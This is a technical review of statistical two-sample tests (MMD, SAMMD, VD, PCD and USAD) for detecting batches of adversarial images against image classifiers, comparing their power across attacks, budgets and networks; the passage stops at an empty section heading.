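The test used 10,000 bootstrap resamples and a 5% false-alarm rate, and clean data passed about 95% of the time, as expected. Grosse and colleagues counted a batch size as sufficient only if the test detected the attack in all 200 repetitions. This standard is demanding, since 200 detections out of 200 suggest a true power of at least 98.5%. The table gives the smallest sufficient batch size and the MMD between attacked and original MNIST images in sets of 1,000.

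| Attack | MMD on MNIST | Batch size, MNIST | Batch size, DREBIN | Batch size, MicroRNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | | | |
| FGSM | 0.603 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 0.14 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Linear SVM attack | 0.524 | 10 | 10 | not run |
| Decision-tree attack | 0.10 | over 500 | 50 | 50 |

Some of these successes were against attacks that were easy to detect. On MNIST, FGSM had a budget of 0.275, or about 70/255, nearly nine times the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10. On DREBIN, FGSM and the SVM attack turn features that should be 0 or 1 into fractions, so a defender could catch them without a statistical test, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge.

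The decision-tree attack on MNIST, which changes about one pixel, left MMD at the level of clean data, and even 500 images were not enough to detect it. This fits with small changes being harder to detect, but size alone doesn't explain the results. If JSMA changes 20 pixels by the full range, its perturbation has an ℓ2 size of √20 ≈ 4.5. FGSM with a smaller budget of 0.07 can reach only 0.07 × 28 ≈ 2.0, yet its MMD was 0.281, twice that of JSMA. This is probably because MMD compares averages over many images. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and an attacker who keeps pixel values valid can only brighten it. FGSM therefore adds a similar grey haze to every image, which shifts the average. JSMA changes different pixels in different images, so much of the effect averages out.

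Harmless changes also raised MMD. Mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306, slightly more than FGSM at 0.07 did, and blurring them raised it to 1.021, more than any of the attacks did.

Grosse and colleagues also ran the test on each class separately. For FGSM on DREBIN, ten inputs were then enough, down from 50. On MNIST the benefit depended on how they sorted the attacked images. In their table, 50 images were enough for both JSMA and the decision-tree attack when sorted by original class. When sorted by the class that the model predicted, JSMA still needed 100 and the decision-tree attack went undetected. However, they write in the text that sorting by predicted class works better. The discrepancy matters because a defender sees only the predicted class.

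Because a batch alarm doesn't identify which inputs were altered, they also retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, the new model put 99.78% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.2 and 83.76% of JSMA examples into that class, while its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. They had trained it on the same kinds of attack, so these rates don't measure how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

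Gao and colleagues report that a later test on CIFAR-10 found the MMD test on raw inputs failing to detect adversarial images.

### From pixels to class probabilities

Giving a batch test fewer, more relevant numbers can make it more sensitive. *Failing Loudly* (2018) compared batch tests for any kind of change in incoming data, and the best of those that examine one number at a time used a classifier's class probabilities. On synthetically altered MNIST data, this test needed the fewest images to detect the change, whatever share of the images had been altered. *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection* (2019) applied the idea to attacks, computing MMD and the related energy distance on class probabilities. For CIFAR-10, this replaces 3,072 pixel values per image with ten probabilities.

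The ten output probabilities may not be enough to detect an attack, however. If PGD makes a network classify a cat as a dog with 99.9% probability, the output is almost the same as for a clean photograph of a dog. The linear layer that turns a ResNet-18's 512 features into ten logits leaves at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting the logits. An attack that optimises only the output does not constrain the features to stay normal in those directions, so a test on hidden features can check for abnormal values there.

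### Why the pixel test failed on photographs

Gao and colleagues asked whether the MMD test's failure on CIFAR-10 meant that clean and adversarial images have the same distribution. They concluded that the distributions differ and that earlier researchers had misused MMD. The Gaussian kernel on pixels was too weak, nobody had tuned its bandwidth for test power, and the calibration wrongly assumed that adversarial images are independent of one another.

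The kernel is weak because it treats all directions in pixel space alike. Suppose two CIFAR-10 photographs are typically 20 apart in ℓ2 distance and the bandwidth σ is also 20, since a common default sets it to the typical distance between images. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of 1.74. MMD² is about 0.005 if the attack makes the same change to every image, but only about 0.00001 if it changes each image in its own random direction, because the average then hardly moves. Detecting the smaller value would take roughly 500 times the effective sample size. Real attacks fall somewhere in between, but photographs lack the shared black background that pushes perturbations of MNIST digits in the same direction. This may be why a test that worked on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10.

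Tuning the bandwidth helps only to a limited extent on raw pixels, because a single bandwidth applies to all 3,072 values. No setting can make the kernel sensitive to the directions an attack uses without also making it sensitive to ordinary differences between photographs.

Dependence between images causes a different kind of error, because it affects the test's threshold rather than the strength of the signal. If a clean batch of 500 images consists of four nearly identical shots of each of 125 scenes, its average score varies about as much as the average of 125 independent images. A permutation test doesn't account for this, because shuffling scatters the four shots across both groups. When the test compares the batch's average score with that of 500 independent reference images, it raises a false alarm about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

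### The SAMMD test

Gao and colleagues' own test, the semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), keeps the MMD formula and changes the kernel:

K(x, y) = [ (1 − τ) · K_f(φ(x), φ(y)) + τ ] · K_p(x, y)

K_f is a Gaussian kernel on the classifier features φ, K_p is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. Two images count as similar if both their features and their pixels are similar. If the feature similarity is 0.1, the pixel similarity is 0.6 and τ is 0.1, the kernel value is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.114. The constant τ stops the feature kernel from reducing the product to zero, so the kernel always remains somewhat sensitive to pixels.

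The features come from the classifier under attack, and SAMMD leaves its weights alone. The test has only three numbers to learn, τ and the two bandwidths, which a few hundred images can determine. It runs in four steps:

1. Divide the clean and the incoming images into a training portion and a test portion.
2. On the training portion, adjust the three numbers by gradient ascent to maximise MMD²/s, where s is the spread in the formula for test power.
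3. Fix the kernel and compute MMD² on the test portion.
4. Compare the result with resampled values from the wild bootstrap, and raise the alarm if it exceeds 95% of them.

The kernel with the largest MMD² isn't always the best at detecting attacks, because some kernels increase the noise along with the signal. A kernel with an MMD² of 0.04 and a spread of 0.4 has a ratio of MMD² to spread of 0.1. Another with an MMD² of 0.02 and a spread of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.2, so it will detect the attack more often in a large batch.

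Keeping the two portions separate prevents the test from raising false alarms more often than its stated rate. With any finite set of clean images, an optimiser can find a kernel that exaggerates chance differences between the two groups, but those differences do not recur in fresh images.

### How the wild bootstrap allows for dependence

The wild bootstrap estimates how large MMD² would be by chance without shuffling images between groups. It pairs the first reference image with the first incoming image, the second with the second, and so on. In the kernel's larger space, each pair has a difference vector that points from the reference image to the incoming one. Hᵢⱼ in the MMD estimate is the inner product of two such vectors, so MMD² measures how strongly the vectors point in a common direction. If the two groups have the same distribution, the vectors have no common direction and largely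 cancel.

To imitate that situation, the wild bootstrap multiplies each difference vector by a random weight with mean zero. This cancels any direction the vectors share but keeps their natural variation. In practice, the bootstrap averages WᵢWⱼHᵢⱼ, where Wᵢ is the weight of pair i, and repeats this with new weights to obtain the chance distribution.

For independent images, independent weights would be enough. To allow for dependence, each weight builds on the previous one:

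Wₜ = e^(−1/ℓ) · Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/ℓ)) · uₜ

Here uₜ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and ℓ sets how far the correlation between weights extends. With ℓ = 20, neighbouring weights have a correlation of 0.95, and weights 60 places apart have a correlation of 0.05. Consecutive near-duplicates therefore receive nearly the same weight, so they reinforce one another in the resampled values as they do in the original estimate, which raises the threshold.

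The method comes from *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014), which warns that the result fails for two-sample tests unless the weights are centred, meaning that their average is subtracted from each. Computing time grows with the square of the number of images and in proportion to the number of resamples. A batch of 500 images has about 250,000 values of Hᵢⱼ, which the computer calculates once and then reweights for each resample.

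The guarantee covers dependence that fades with distance in the sequence. An attacker could make four versions of each photograph and scatter them at random through a batch of 500. About three-quarters of the matching pairs would then be more than 60 places apart, and with ℓ = 20 the bootstrap would treat them as nearly unrelated. The consequences are limited because an alarm on a batch of adversarial images is correct anyway. False alarms come from clean batches, where near-duplicates such as video frames usually arrive in order.

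### What the 2021 experiments found

Gao and colleagues attacked two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photos. They used the five standard attacks and also ran Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, on its own. The budgets ranged from 6/255 to 20/255, the iterative attacks took 20 steps, and each batch had 500 images.

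The code that Gao, Liu and colleagues published includes the tests they used for comparison:

| Test | How it compares the two groups |
|---|---|
| MMD-G | MMD with a Gaussian kernel |
| MMD-O | The same, with an optimised bandwidth |
| MMD-D | MMD with a deep kernel, for which a neural network is trained |
| ME | Average kernel similarity to a set of optimised points |
| SCF | The same kind of comparison at a set of optimised frequencies |
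| C2ST-S and C2ST-L | A new classifier learns to tell the groups apart |

SAMMD had the highest power overall. It did better than MMD-O, which has a tuned bandwidth but no features, and MMD-D, which has to learn its features from the images available for the test, so neither tuning nor a flexible kernel can account for its whole advantage. SAMMD takes its features from the attacked classifier, which had already learned them from tens of thousands of labelled images and is the network whose output the attacker set out to change.

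Gao and colleagues also compared features from different layers and chose the last hidden layer because it gave the best detection. This makes sense if a perturbation grows as it passes through the network. Near the input, the activations still resemble the pixels, and ordinary differences between photographs are much larger than the changes made by the attack. Near the output, the network has discarded much of that variety, while a successful attack must have moved the features far enough to change the label.

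Two other kinds of features did not yield usable tests. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image's features, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from a class average relative to the normal spread. Researchers had used both in single-input detectors, but the batch tests that Gao and colleagues built on them raised too many false alarms on clean data to be valid. High power means little when a test raises too many false alarms, because one that flags 90% of attacked batches and 40% of clean ones might have ordinary power once its threshold is corrected. The result rules out those two batch tests as built, but does not show how useful the features are in other detectors.

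SAMMD's power figures depend on favourable tuning. Gao and colleagues tuned the kernel on a separate portion of the same attacked data that they used for testing, so it had already adapted to the attack, the budget and the network. Defenders can do the same only by setting aside some of the suspicious images for tuning, which requires more images from the same attack. Otherwise, they must tune on attacks they generate themselves, which may not resemble the real one. Grosse and colleagues' kernel test needed no adversarial examples in advance, so moving from pixels to features increased power but also required more data.

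The code's description recommends SAMMD for adversarial data "generated by any methods", a broader claim than the experiments support. Even the smallest perturbation budget tested, 6/255, allows an ℓ2 size of up to 1.30 on a CIFAR-10 image. That is about four times the mean of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner reported for their original attack with a random target label, and more than seven times their mean of 0.17 with the nearest wrong label.

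## Test power by attack, budget and network

The 2021 experiments used batches of 500 images and no budget below 6/255. Five years later, Zhou and colleagues tested batches of only 50 images at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, comparing SAMMD with three new tests: VD, PCD and USAD. They found no single order of difficulty for the five attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack is the easiest attack for SAMMD to detect at 4/255, but at 1/255 VD detects AutoAttack in only 26% of batches and FGSM in 79%. The order also changes between networks. Their CW attack works within a fixed budget, so these results do not show whether minimum-norm attacks are harder to detect.

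### Variance discrepancy

VD compares how widely the classifier features spread in the two groups. For a set Z of images with features φ(z), the spread is

V(Z) = average of k(φ(z), φ(z)) − average of k(φ(z), φ(z′)) over pairs with z ≠ z′

and the statistic for a reference set X and an incoming batch Y is

VD(X, Y) = (V(X) − V(Y))²

With a Gaussian kernel the first average is always 1, so V is 1 minus the average similarity of two different images. If that similarity is 0.30 among clean images and 0.22 among attacked ones, V is 0.70 for the clean images and 0.78 for the attacked ones, and VD is the squared difference, 0.08² = 0.0064. Because the difference is squared, VD is the same whether the attack widens or narrows the spread by a given amount.

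VD does not depend on where the features lie. If an attack moved the features of every image by the same vector, the distances between attacked images would not change and VD would be zero, although MMD could detect the shift. But VD needs only one number from each group, and a batch of 50 is enough to estimate it fairly well. Zhou and colleagues compared VD with the maximum variance discrepancy (MVD), an older statistic that compares the full pattern of variation in the kernel's space instead of its total. VD had higher power against all four attacks they tried. The gap was largest for FGSM (0.957 against 0.522) and smallest for CW (0.453 against 0.432).

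### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

PCD compares how the features react to random noise. For an image x with noise δ₁, …, δ_K added to its pixels, the covariance matrix of the features is

Cₓ = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (φ(x + δₖ) − φ̄)(φ(x + δₖ) − φ̄)ᵀ

where φ̄ is the average of the K feature vectors. Zhou and colleagues use K = 200 and noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 per pixel value. PCD is the squared MMD between the two groups of matrices:

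PCD = E[ρ(Cₓ, Cₓ′)] + E[ρ(C_y, C_y′)] − 2E[ρ(Cₓ, C_y)]

x and x′ are clean images, y and y′ are incoming images, and ρ is a Gaussian kernel on the matrices or on their logarithms. With logarithms, the kernel depends only on ratios, so doubling the response to noise is as large a difference as halving it.

For noise this weak, the features change almost linearly. If J is the matrix of the features' slopes with respect to the pixels, then φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ, and Cₓ is approximately (1/255)² · JJᵀ. PCD therefore compares how steep the feature map is around clean and incoming images. The map is probably steep between two classes, where a small change to the image moves the features from one cluster to another, and flatter well inside a class. PCD can raise an alarm whether attacked images respond to noise more or less than clean ones do.

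The noise makes PCD slower than VD. With 50 images in each group, a PCD test took 0.117 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.759 seconds on ImageNet, while a VD test took about 0.015 seconds on each. In a trial against PGD, power stayed at about 0.50 when the number of noise samples per image was cut from 200 to 100, but fell to 0.35 with 50 samples.

### Combining the two

USAD puts the two statistics into a vector u = (VD, PCD) and computes

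T = uᵀ S⁻¹ u

where S is the covariance matrix of VD and PCD on clean data. To estimate S, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly draw two separate groups from a pool of clean images and record both statistics. Suppose that VD and PCD each have a standard deviation of 0.01 on clean data, and that a batch scores 0.03 on VD and 0.02 on PCD. If the two are uncorrelated, T = 3² + 2² = 13. If their correlation is 0.5, T is 9.3, because part of the second score merely repeats the first. The threshold for T comes from a permutation test with S held fixed. The false-alarm guarantee requires that S come from clean images other than those in the test.

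This weighting helps a little. Against PGD at 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the power was 0.769 for VD alone, 0.752 for a plain sum of the standardised statistics, and 0.797 for USAD. At 2/255, USAD matched VD. Adding MMD as a third statistic reduced the power from 0.769 to 0.611 at 1/255 and from 0.775 to 0.697 at 2/255. A statistic with little signal still adds noise, so the threshold has to rise. For example, the 5% threshold for a sum of squared standard normal variables is 6.0 with two terms and 7.8 with three.

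### How Zhou and colleagues ran the comparison

The power figures come from attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 500 random ImageNet images. Each test used a batch of 50 adversarial images that had fooled the network, with no clean images mixed in, and ran at α = 5% with 100 permutations. Each power figure is an average over 1,000 repetitions, so its standard error from random sampling is at most about 0.016. This error does not include variation from the choice of images or the training of the network. On ImageNet, with at most 500 adversarial images to draw from, each image appears in about 100 or more of the 1,000 batches.

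The iterative attacks took five steps of size ε/5, compared with 20 steps in the 2021 experiments. Five steps add up to ε, so under BIM a single step in the opposite direction leaves a pixel changed by only 0.6ε. FGSM always uses the full ε, so it changes pixels more than BIM does. AutoAttack sets its own step sizes and normally searches for much longer, so the five-step limit may not apply to it.

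### Results on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18

| Test | ε | AutoAttack | BIM | CW | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 1/255 | 0.160 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.190 | 0.192 |
| SAMMD | 2/255 | 0.554 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.226 | 0.200 |
| SAMMD | 4/255 | 0.986 | 0.792 | 0.478 | 0.682 | 0.832 |
| SAMMD | 8/255 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| PCD | 1/255 | 0.222 | 0.125 | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.251 |
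| PCD | 2/255 | 0.752 | 0.274 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.257 |
| PCD | 4/255 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 8/255 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1/255 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.507 | 0.794 | 0.653 |
| VD | 2/255 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.756 | 0.835 | 0.687 |
| VD | 4/255 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| VD | 8/255 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1/255 | 0.298 | 0.219 | 0.528 | 0.810 | 0.663 |
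| USAD | 2/255 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.850 | 0.842 | 0.925 |
| USAD | 4/255 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 8/255 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At 8/255, every test detects nearly every batch, whatever the attack. Power differs most between attacks at small budgets. At 4/255, SAMMD's power is highest against AutoAttack (0.986), followed by PGD, BIM, FGSM and CW (0.478), though PGD's place is uncertain because other runs at this setting gave a power as low as 0.56. At 1/255, the order for VD, from highest power to lowest, is FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and BIM.

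VD's ranking of attacks by test power also changes with the budget, so the ranking at one budget is a poor guide to the ranking at the next. FGSM is the easiest attack for VD to detect at 1/255 but the only one it sometimes misses at 4/255. Between 1/255 and 2/255, VD's power rises from 0.261 to 1.000 for AutoAttack but only from 0.653 to 0.687 for PGD.

How far each attack moves the features is a more plausible explanation for SAMMD's ranking than how much it changes the pixels. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget, yet at 4/255 SAMMD detects it less often than BIM. FGSM takes one step along a gradient that is accurate only near the original image, so much of its pixel change may have little effect on the features. AutoAttack searches longest for a high loss and probably pushes images furthest into the wrong class, which would produce the large feature displacement that MMD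 needs.

### Spread and distance from the boundary

To explain the other two tests, Zhou and colleagues measured the attacked images directly at 1/255. They compared the spread V of each batch with that of 50 clean images and averaged the absolute difference over 1,000 batches:

| Attack | Change in spread | Power of VD |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.046 | 0.261 |
| CW | 0.070 | 0.507 |
| PGD | 0.080 | 0.653 |
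| FGSM | 0.140 | 0.794 |

The two columns rise together, but VD is the square of the difference in spread, so comparing them is close to comparing VD with itself. The measurement shows that FGSM changes the spread most, but not why.

The test detects FGSM less often than the attack's change in spread would predict. If the estimated difference in spread has a normally distributed sampling error, a standard error of about 0.034 reproduces the power for AutoAttack, CW and PGD. With the same error, FGSM's change of 0.140 should give a power of about 0.98 instead of 0.794. FGSM batches therefore probably vary more in spread, and some probably hardly differ from clean images.

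For PCD, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the features of each attacked image lie from the nearest boundary of the predicted class:

dist(y) = minimum over c ≠ ĉ of (s_ĉ(y) − s_c(y)) / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

Here ĉ is the predicted class, s_c is the logit of class c and w_c is the list of weights for that class in the last layer. This is the feature-space distance that a successful attack has to cover, measured on the far side of the boundary. The ResNet-18 used by Zhou and colleagues has 64 features in its last hidden layer instead of the usual 512. For AutoAttack, the average distance was 2.112 and PCD had a power of 0.222. FGSM had the smallest distance and the highest power, 0.311. Zhou and colleagues describe the relation between distance and power across attacks as a tendency, and PCD's power varies little at this budget.

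In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) found a similar dependence on boundary distance in text classifiers, where existing detectors succeed in large part because attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes.

### What happens when only successful attacks count

At a budget of 1/255, VD and PCD detect FGSM most easily, even though it is the weakest of the five attacks. This is likely because Zhou and colleagues kept only the images that fooled the network. At such a small budget, a weak attack succeeds mainly on images that the network nearly got wrong anyway.

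Suppose the true class's lead on clean images is spread evenly between 0 and 20. A weak attack that can cut the lead by up to 2 succeeds on 10% of the images, and the wrong class then leads by 1 on average. A stronger attack that can cut it by up to 8 succeeds on 40%, and the wrong class then leads by 4 on average. The images that the weak attack fools therefore end up closer to the boundary. They were also unusual before the attack, when their average lead was 1, compared with 10 for all clean images.

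A batch test would then respond partly to the selection of difficult photographs and partly to the perturbation. The selection effect would be stronger if the batches included images that the network misclassified before the attack. A control batch of the successful attacks' unaltered originals would separate the effect of selection from that of the perturbation, but the power tables do not include one.

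Ordinary differences between photographs have a smaller effect. Zhou and colleagues ran the tests on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs for the same ten classes. PCD flagged 7.8% of batches and VD flagged 9.8%, somewhat above the intended 5%. However, those photographs were a broad sample, not only images close to a class boundary.

Selection could also explain why VD's ranking changes so abruptly. With a larger budget, an attack succeeds on more ordinary images, which weakens the selection effect, and moves the features further, which strengthens the signal. AutoAttack may already succeed on a wide range of images at 1/255, leaving little selection effect, and at 2/255 it may move their features far enough to change the spread clearly. FGSM still fails on many images at 2/255, so its batches would change more slowly.

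PCD's results suggest even more clearly that two effects are at work. Its power against CW falls from 0.234 at 1/255 to 0.192 at 2/255, then rises to 0.862 at 3/255. In a separate run against PGD, its power fell from 0.344 to 0.175, then rose to 0.313. At 8/255 it reaches 1.000 for every attack. If closeness to the boundary were the only cause, power should keep falling as larger budgets push images deeper into the wrong class.

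One explanation is that PCD detects two opposite kinds of abnormality. The features of attacked images near the boundary probably respond to noise more strongly than those of clean images, while the features of attacked images deep inside the wrong class may respond more weakly. Attacked images in between would respond much like clean ones, so power would dip. If so, PCD's excellent results at large budgets come from unusual stability, not from the instability that motivated the test. Comparing the average size of the covariance matrices for clean and attacked images would show whether this explanation is right.

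### The same attacks on other networks

Zhou and colleagues ran the same attacks on two larger CIFAR-10 networks, WideResNet-28 and WideResNet-70, and on two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of passing small filters across the image. The test always used features from the network under attack. The table gives the test's power at 4/255.

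| Network | Test | AutoAttack | BIM | CW | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SAMMD | 0.986 | 0.792 | 0.478 | 0.682 | 0.832 |
| | PCD | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| | VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | SAMMD | 0.748 | 0.287 | 0.356 | 0.497 | 0.367 |
| | PCD | 0.997 | 0.613 | 0.910 | 0.999 | 0.937 |
| | VD | 1.000 | 0.737 | 0.484 | 0.999 | 0.321 |
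| WideResNet-70, CIFAR-10 | SAMMD | 0.943 | 0.416 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.485 |
| | PCD | 1.000 | 0.773 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| | VD | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.844 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SAMMD | 0.953 | 0.467 | 0.491 | 0.402 | 0.450 |
| | PCD | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.939 |
| | VD | 1.000 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.516 | 0.919 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | SAMMD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.949 |
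| | PCD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.766 | 1.000 |

The hardest attack for SAMMD to detect is CW on ResNet-18, BIM on both WideResNets, FGSM on ResNet-50 and PGD on the transformer. AutoAttack is the easiest, or tied for easiest, on every network, which fits the idea that it moves the features furthest.

The detection rate changes across networks as much as the order does. With the same dataset and budget, SAMMD detects BIM in 79% of batches on ResNet-18 and 29% on WideResNet-28. On the transformer, it detects BIM in every batch. These differences may arise because some networks amplify perturbations more, or because the features of clean images vary more in some networks than in others. The power figures alone cannot separate these causes.

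VD's power against FGSM depends strongly on the network. VD detects the attack in 94.5% of batches on ResNet-18 and 51.6% on ResNet-50. At a budget of 1/255, it detects 79.4% on ResNet-18 and 4.3% on ResNet-50, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The selection effect may contribute here too. A budget of 1/255 allows a perturbation seven times as large in ℓ2 norm on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image as on a CIFAR-10 image, so FGSM probably succeeds on a much wider range of ImageNet photographs.

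On the transformer, VD's power against FGSM rises and then mostly falls as the budget grows from 1/255 to 8/255: 0.533, 0.765, 0.811, 0.766, 0.721, 0.655, 0.704 and 0.643. SAMMD reaches 1.000 from 2/255 and PCD from 1/255, so the attacked images clearly differ from clean ones, but not reliably in total spread. For instance, an attack can scatter images of the same class while drawing different classes together, and the two effects partly cancel in V. Zhou and colleagues suggest that certain statistics may respond poorly to certain attacks on transformers.

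A perturbation's size in pixel space also does not predict power across datasets. At 1/255, an ImageNet perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5, close to the 1.74 that 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. Yet SAMMD's power is at least 0.948 against every attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at 8/255, and only 0.051 to 0.107 on ImageNet with ResNet-50 at 1/255. The small budget matters because power depends on how far the perturbation moves the network's features compared with the normal variation among clean images. Larger images allow a larger ℓ2 norm without necessarily moving the features further.

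### Other MMD tests and the reach of USAD

The order changes even among tests that all use MMD. On the WideResNets, Zhou and colleagues also tried MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL, which combine MMD values from several kernels:

| Test on WideResNet-28, 4/255 | AutoAttack | BIM | CW | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.748 | 0.287 | 0.356 | 0.497 | 0.367 |
| MMDAgg | 0.992 | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.735 | 0.682 |
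| MMD-FUSE | 1.000 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.967 | 0.748 |
| MMD-DUAL | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.882 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.860 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.959 |

MMD-DUAL has much lower power against BIM than against CW, while MMD-FUSE has slightly higher power against BIM. All three tests have much higher power than SAMMD against every attack, so SAMMD's weakness on small batches does not show the best MMD can do. Zhou and colleagues limited each of these tests to two kernels to match the two statistics in USAD. This makes the comparison even in one respect, but may understate the tests' power with their usual settings.

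USAD had the highest power, or tied for the highest, against every attack on both WideResNets. Its advantage came from combining VD and PCD, which are weak against different attacks. On WideResNet-28, VD detected 32% of PGD batches, PCD detected 94%, and USAD detected 96%. For BIM, VD detected 73.7%, PCD 61.3%, and USAD 86.0%. That improvement over the better single statistic was larger than the one against PGD on ResNet-18, where VD alone was nearly as good as USAD.

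With batches of 50 and budgets of 4/255 and above, USAD's power is at least 0.966 against all five attacks on the ResNets in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, with the lowest figure for FGSM on ResNet-50. Zhou and colleagues state that detection is almost perfect at these budgets, but on WideResNet-28 USAD misses 14% of BIM batches at 4/255. At 1/255, USAD detects every attack on the transformer but is unreliable on both ResNets. Its power on ResNet-18 ranges from 0.219 for BIM to 0.810 for FGSM. On ResNet-50, FGSM is instead the hardest attack to detect, at 0.135, and AutoAttack is the easiest, at 0.748.

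### What the Carlini-Wagner results measure

In SAMMD's results on ResNet-18, CW appears to be the hardest attack to detect at budgets of 2/255 and above. However, Zhou and colleagues gave CW the same budget ε, step size of ε/5 and five iterations as BIM and PGD. This makes their version a fixed-budget attack, so its results do not show whether attacks that minimise the perturbation are harder to detect.

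They do not state which loss it uses, though the CW margin is the natural choice. Gao and colleagues generated their FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW images with a single script, which is consistent with the same fixed-budget treatment but does not show which loss they used.

The confidence parameter κ also matters for this version. With κ = 0, the margin loss becomes flat once the wrong class leads, so the gradient is zero and a sign-based attack stops moving. Such an attack would leave images within one step of the boundary, even though it never tries to shrink the perturbation. With a large κ, the attack would continue and behave much like PGD. Stopping early could explain why SAMMD has less power against CW than against BIM on ResNet-18 (0.478 versus 0.792). On the other convolutional networks, SAMMD has at least as much power against CW as against BIM, and on ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70 its power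 against CW is within about 0.04 of its power against PGD. One would expect these results if this version of CW worked much like PGD.

VD and PCD reverse the apparent disadvantage on CW. At 3/255 on ResNet-18, SAMMD detects CW in 30% of batches, PCD in 86% and VD in all. The CW images differ clearly from clean ones in spread and in their response to noise, whatever loss produced them. The only attack in the paper that minimises ℓ2 size also tries to evade the detector, so its results don't isolate the effect of minimising the perturbation.

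### Attacks under other norms

The attacks with an ℓ2 budget are closer in size to the original CW attack. Zhou and colleagues ran them with ε from 48/255 to 104/255, or 0.19 to 0.41, which overlaps the averages of 0.17 to 0.33 for Carlini and Wagner's own perturbations. USAD again outperformed the earlier batch tests, which suggests that small ℓ2 size alone does not remove USAD's advantage. However, these attacks raised the loss within a budget, whereas CW looks for the smallest successful change.

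For ℓ1 attacks, the budget limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 adds up to about 12, but an attacker can also concentrate the changes on a few values. At a budget of 10, VD detected 97.7% of the batches and PCD only 23.1%. At a budget of 30, VD detected 100% and PCD 71.9%.

Sparse-PGD limits the number of pixels changed but not the size of each change. Zhou and colleagues let it change 10, 20, 50 or 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and VD and USAD detected practically every batch. Such perturbations can still be large. Changing ten pixels over their full range gives an ℓ2 size of up to √30 ≈ 5.5, about three times the maximum under an 8/255 budget.

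Their last variation was a sparse attack on a network that recognises actions in videos. They treated 40 frames from a clip as a batch and compared clean and attacked clips from the same class. The test detected 81.5% of 65 attacked videos and raised no false alarms on pairs of clean clips. The videos came from only two classes, archery and applying eye make-up.

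## Batch size, diluted batches and attacks made on another network

The comparisons so far mostly used batches of 50 images, all adversarial, with features from the network under attack. A defender may have only ten images, a batch in which most images are clean, or an attack made on another network. Zhou and colleagues varied each of these conditions. Small batches and added clean images weaken SAMMD much more than VD. When the attacks are made on another network, SAMMD's detection rate for AutoAttack falls by more than half, and FGSM becomes the easiest attack for it to detect.

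### Smaller batches

The table shows test power against PGD at 4/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Test | 10 images | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
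| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SAMMD's detection rate nearly triples between 10 and 50 images and keeps rising with larger batches. In a separate run of MMD on classifier features, the power was 59% with 20 images, 78% with 50 and 91% with 100.

VD and USAD need only ten images here, but VD would need more on WideResNet-28, where it misses most PGD batches of 50 at the same budget.

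### MMD tests with several kernels

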